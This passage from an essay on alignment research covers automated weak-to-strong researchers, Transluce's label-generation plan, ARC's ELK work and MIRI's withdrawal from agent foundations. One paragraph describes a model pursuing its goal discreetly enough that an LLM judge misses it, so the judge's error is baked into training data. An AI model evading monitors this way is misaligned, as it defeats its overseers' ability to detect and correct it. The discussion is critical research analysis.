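An earlier Anthropic project chose a task closer to the delegation problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. In a hypothetical example, if the weak teacher scores 60 per cent and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that scores 70 per cent has recovered half the gap.

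Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, using four promising methods from earlier work. The agents reached 97 per cent after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of research, which cost about $18,000. By this measure they had nearly solved the problem for these two small models on a chat data set. But setting the top of the gap requires correct labels, so the vault's owners could calculate the measure only for questions they can already answer, and the human simulator also answers those correctly.

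Transluce proposes a different answer to the problem of labels. It would generate about 100,000 programs and run each on about 10,000 inputs, giving about a billion examples. It argues that this training data "can never be 'wrong'" because the computer records what each program actually output. The record is correct, but the output often depends on the verdict of a language model acting as judge. If another model pursues its goal so discreetly that the judge notices nothing, the program records the judge's mistake, and the assistant learns to predict it. The same problem arises when a person watches the video and labels it wrongly.

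Transluce intends to proceed in stages, as developers did with successive GPT models. It will start with models of one to eight billion parameters and move to larger ones only if specified results appear, such as a falling error on held-out data and better performance on one task after training on others. ARC's breaker would look for any case in which the method fails, however rare. With a plan like Transluce's, researchers can learn quickly that the method is not working, which has been difficult in ARC's research. They are less able to detect a failure that begins only when the model under study is smarter than every judge.

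### People and institutions

The clearest joint work comes from individuals, most obviously Christiano. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Soares cast as ELK's advocate, later helped write the measurement tampering benchmarks. Abram Demski of MIRI proposed a test for reporters that ARC discussed with the contest entries. Paul Rapoport wrote *Understanding Trust* with Demski and Norman Hsia, and is also an author of the impossibility theorem. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a co-author of both Anthropic studies of automated researchers, appears to be the Kirchner who explained Eisenstat's theory of condensation and tested it on GPT-2 small.

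A few people's careers don't show that the two fields merged, and MIRI, which had housed one of the fields, has largely withdrawn from it. MIRI describes its focus from 2013 as agent foundations, and from 2017 to 2020 as a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects. In 2024 it put policy and public communication first. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and had relatively more hope that governments would agree to halt work on the most advanced AI for a long time.

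The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Scott Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. Later that year, in reply to a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that the organisation still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

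MIRI's stated reasons for withdrawing were time and politics, so its withdrawal was not a judgement on ELK or on working with machine-learning researchers. It also does not show that agent foundations moved towards machine learning. It did leave some of the theorists without an employer focused mainly on their subject. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport published their work on trust the following year, and Rapoport's work on ELK appeared a year later.
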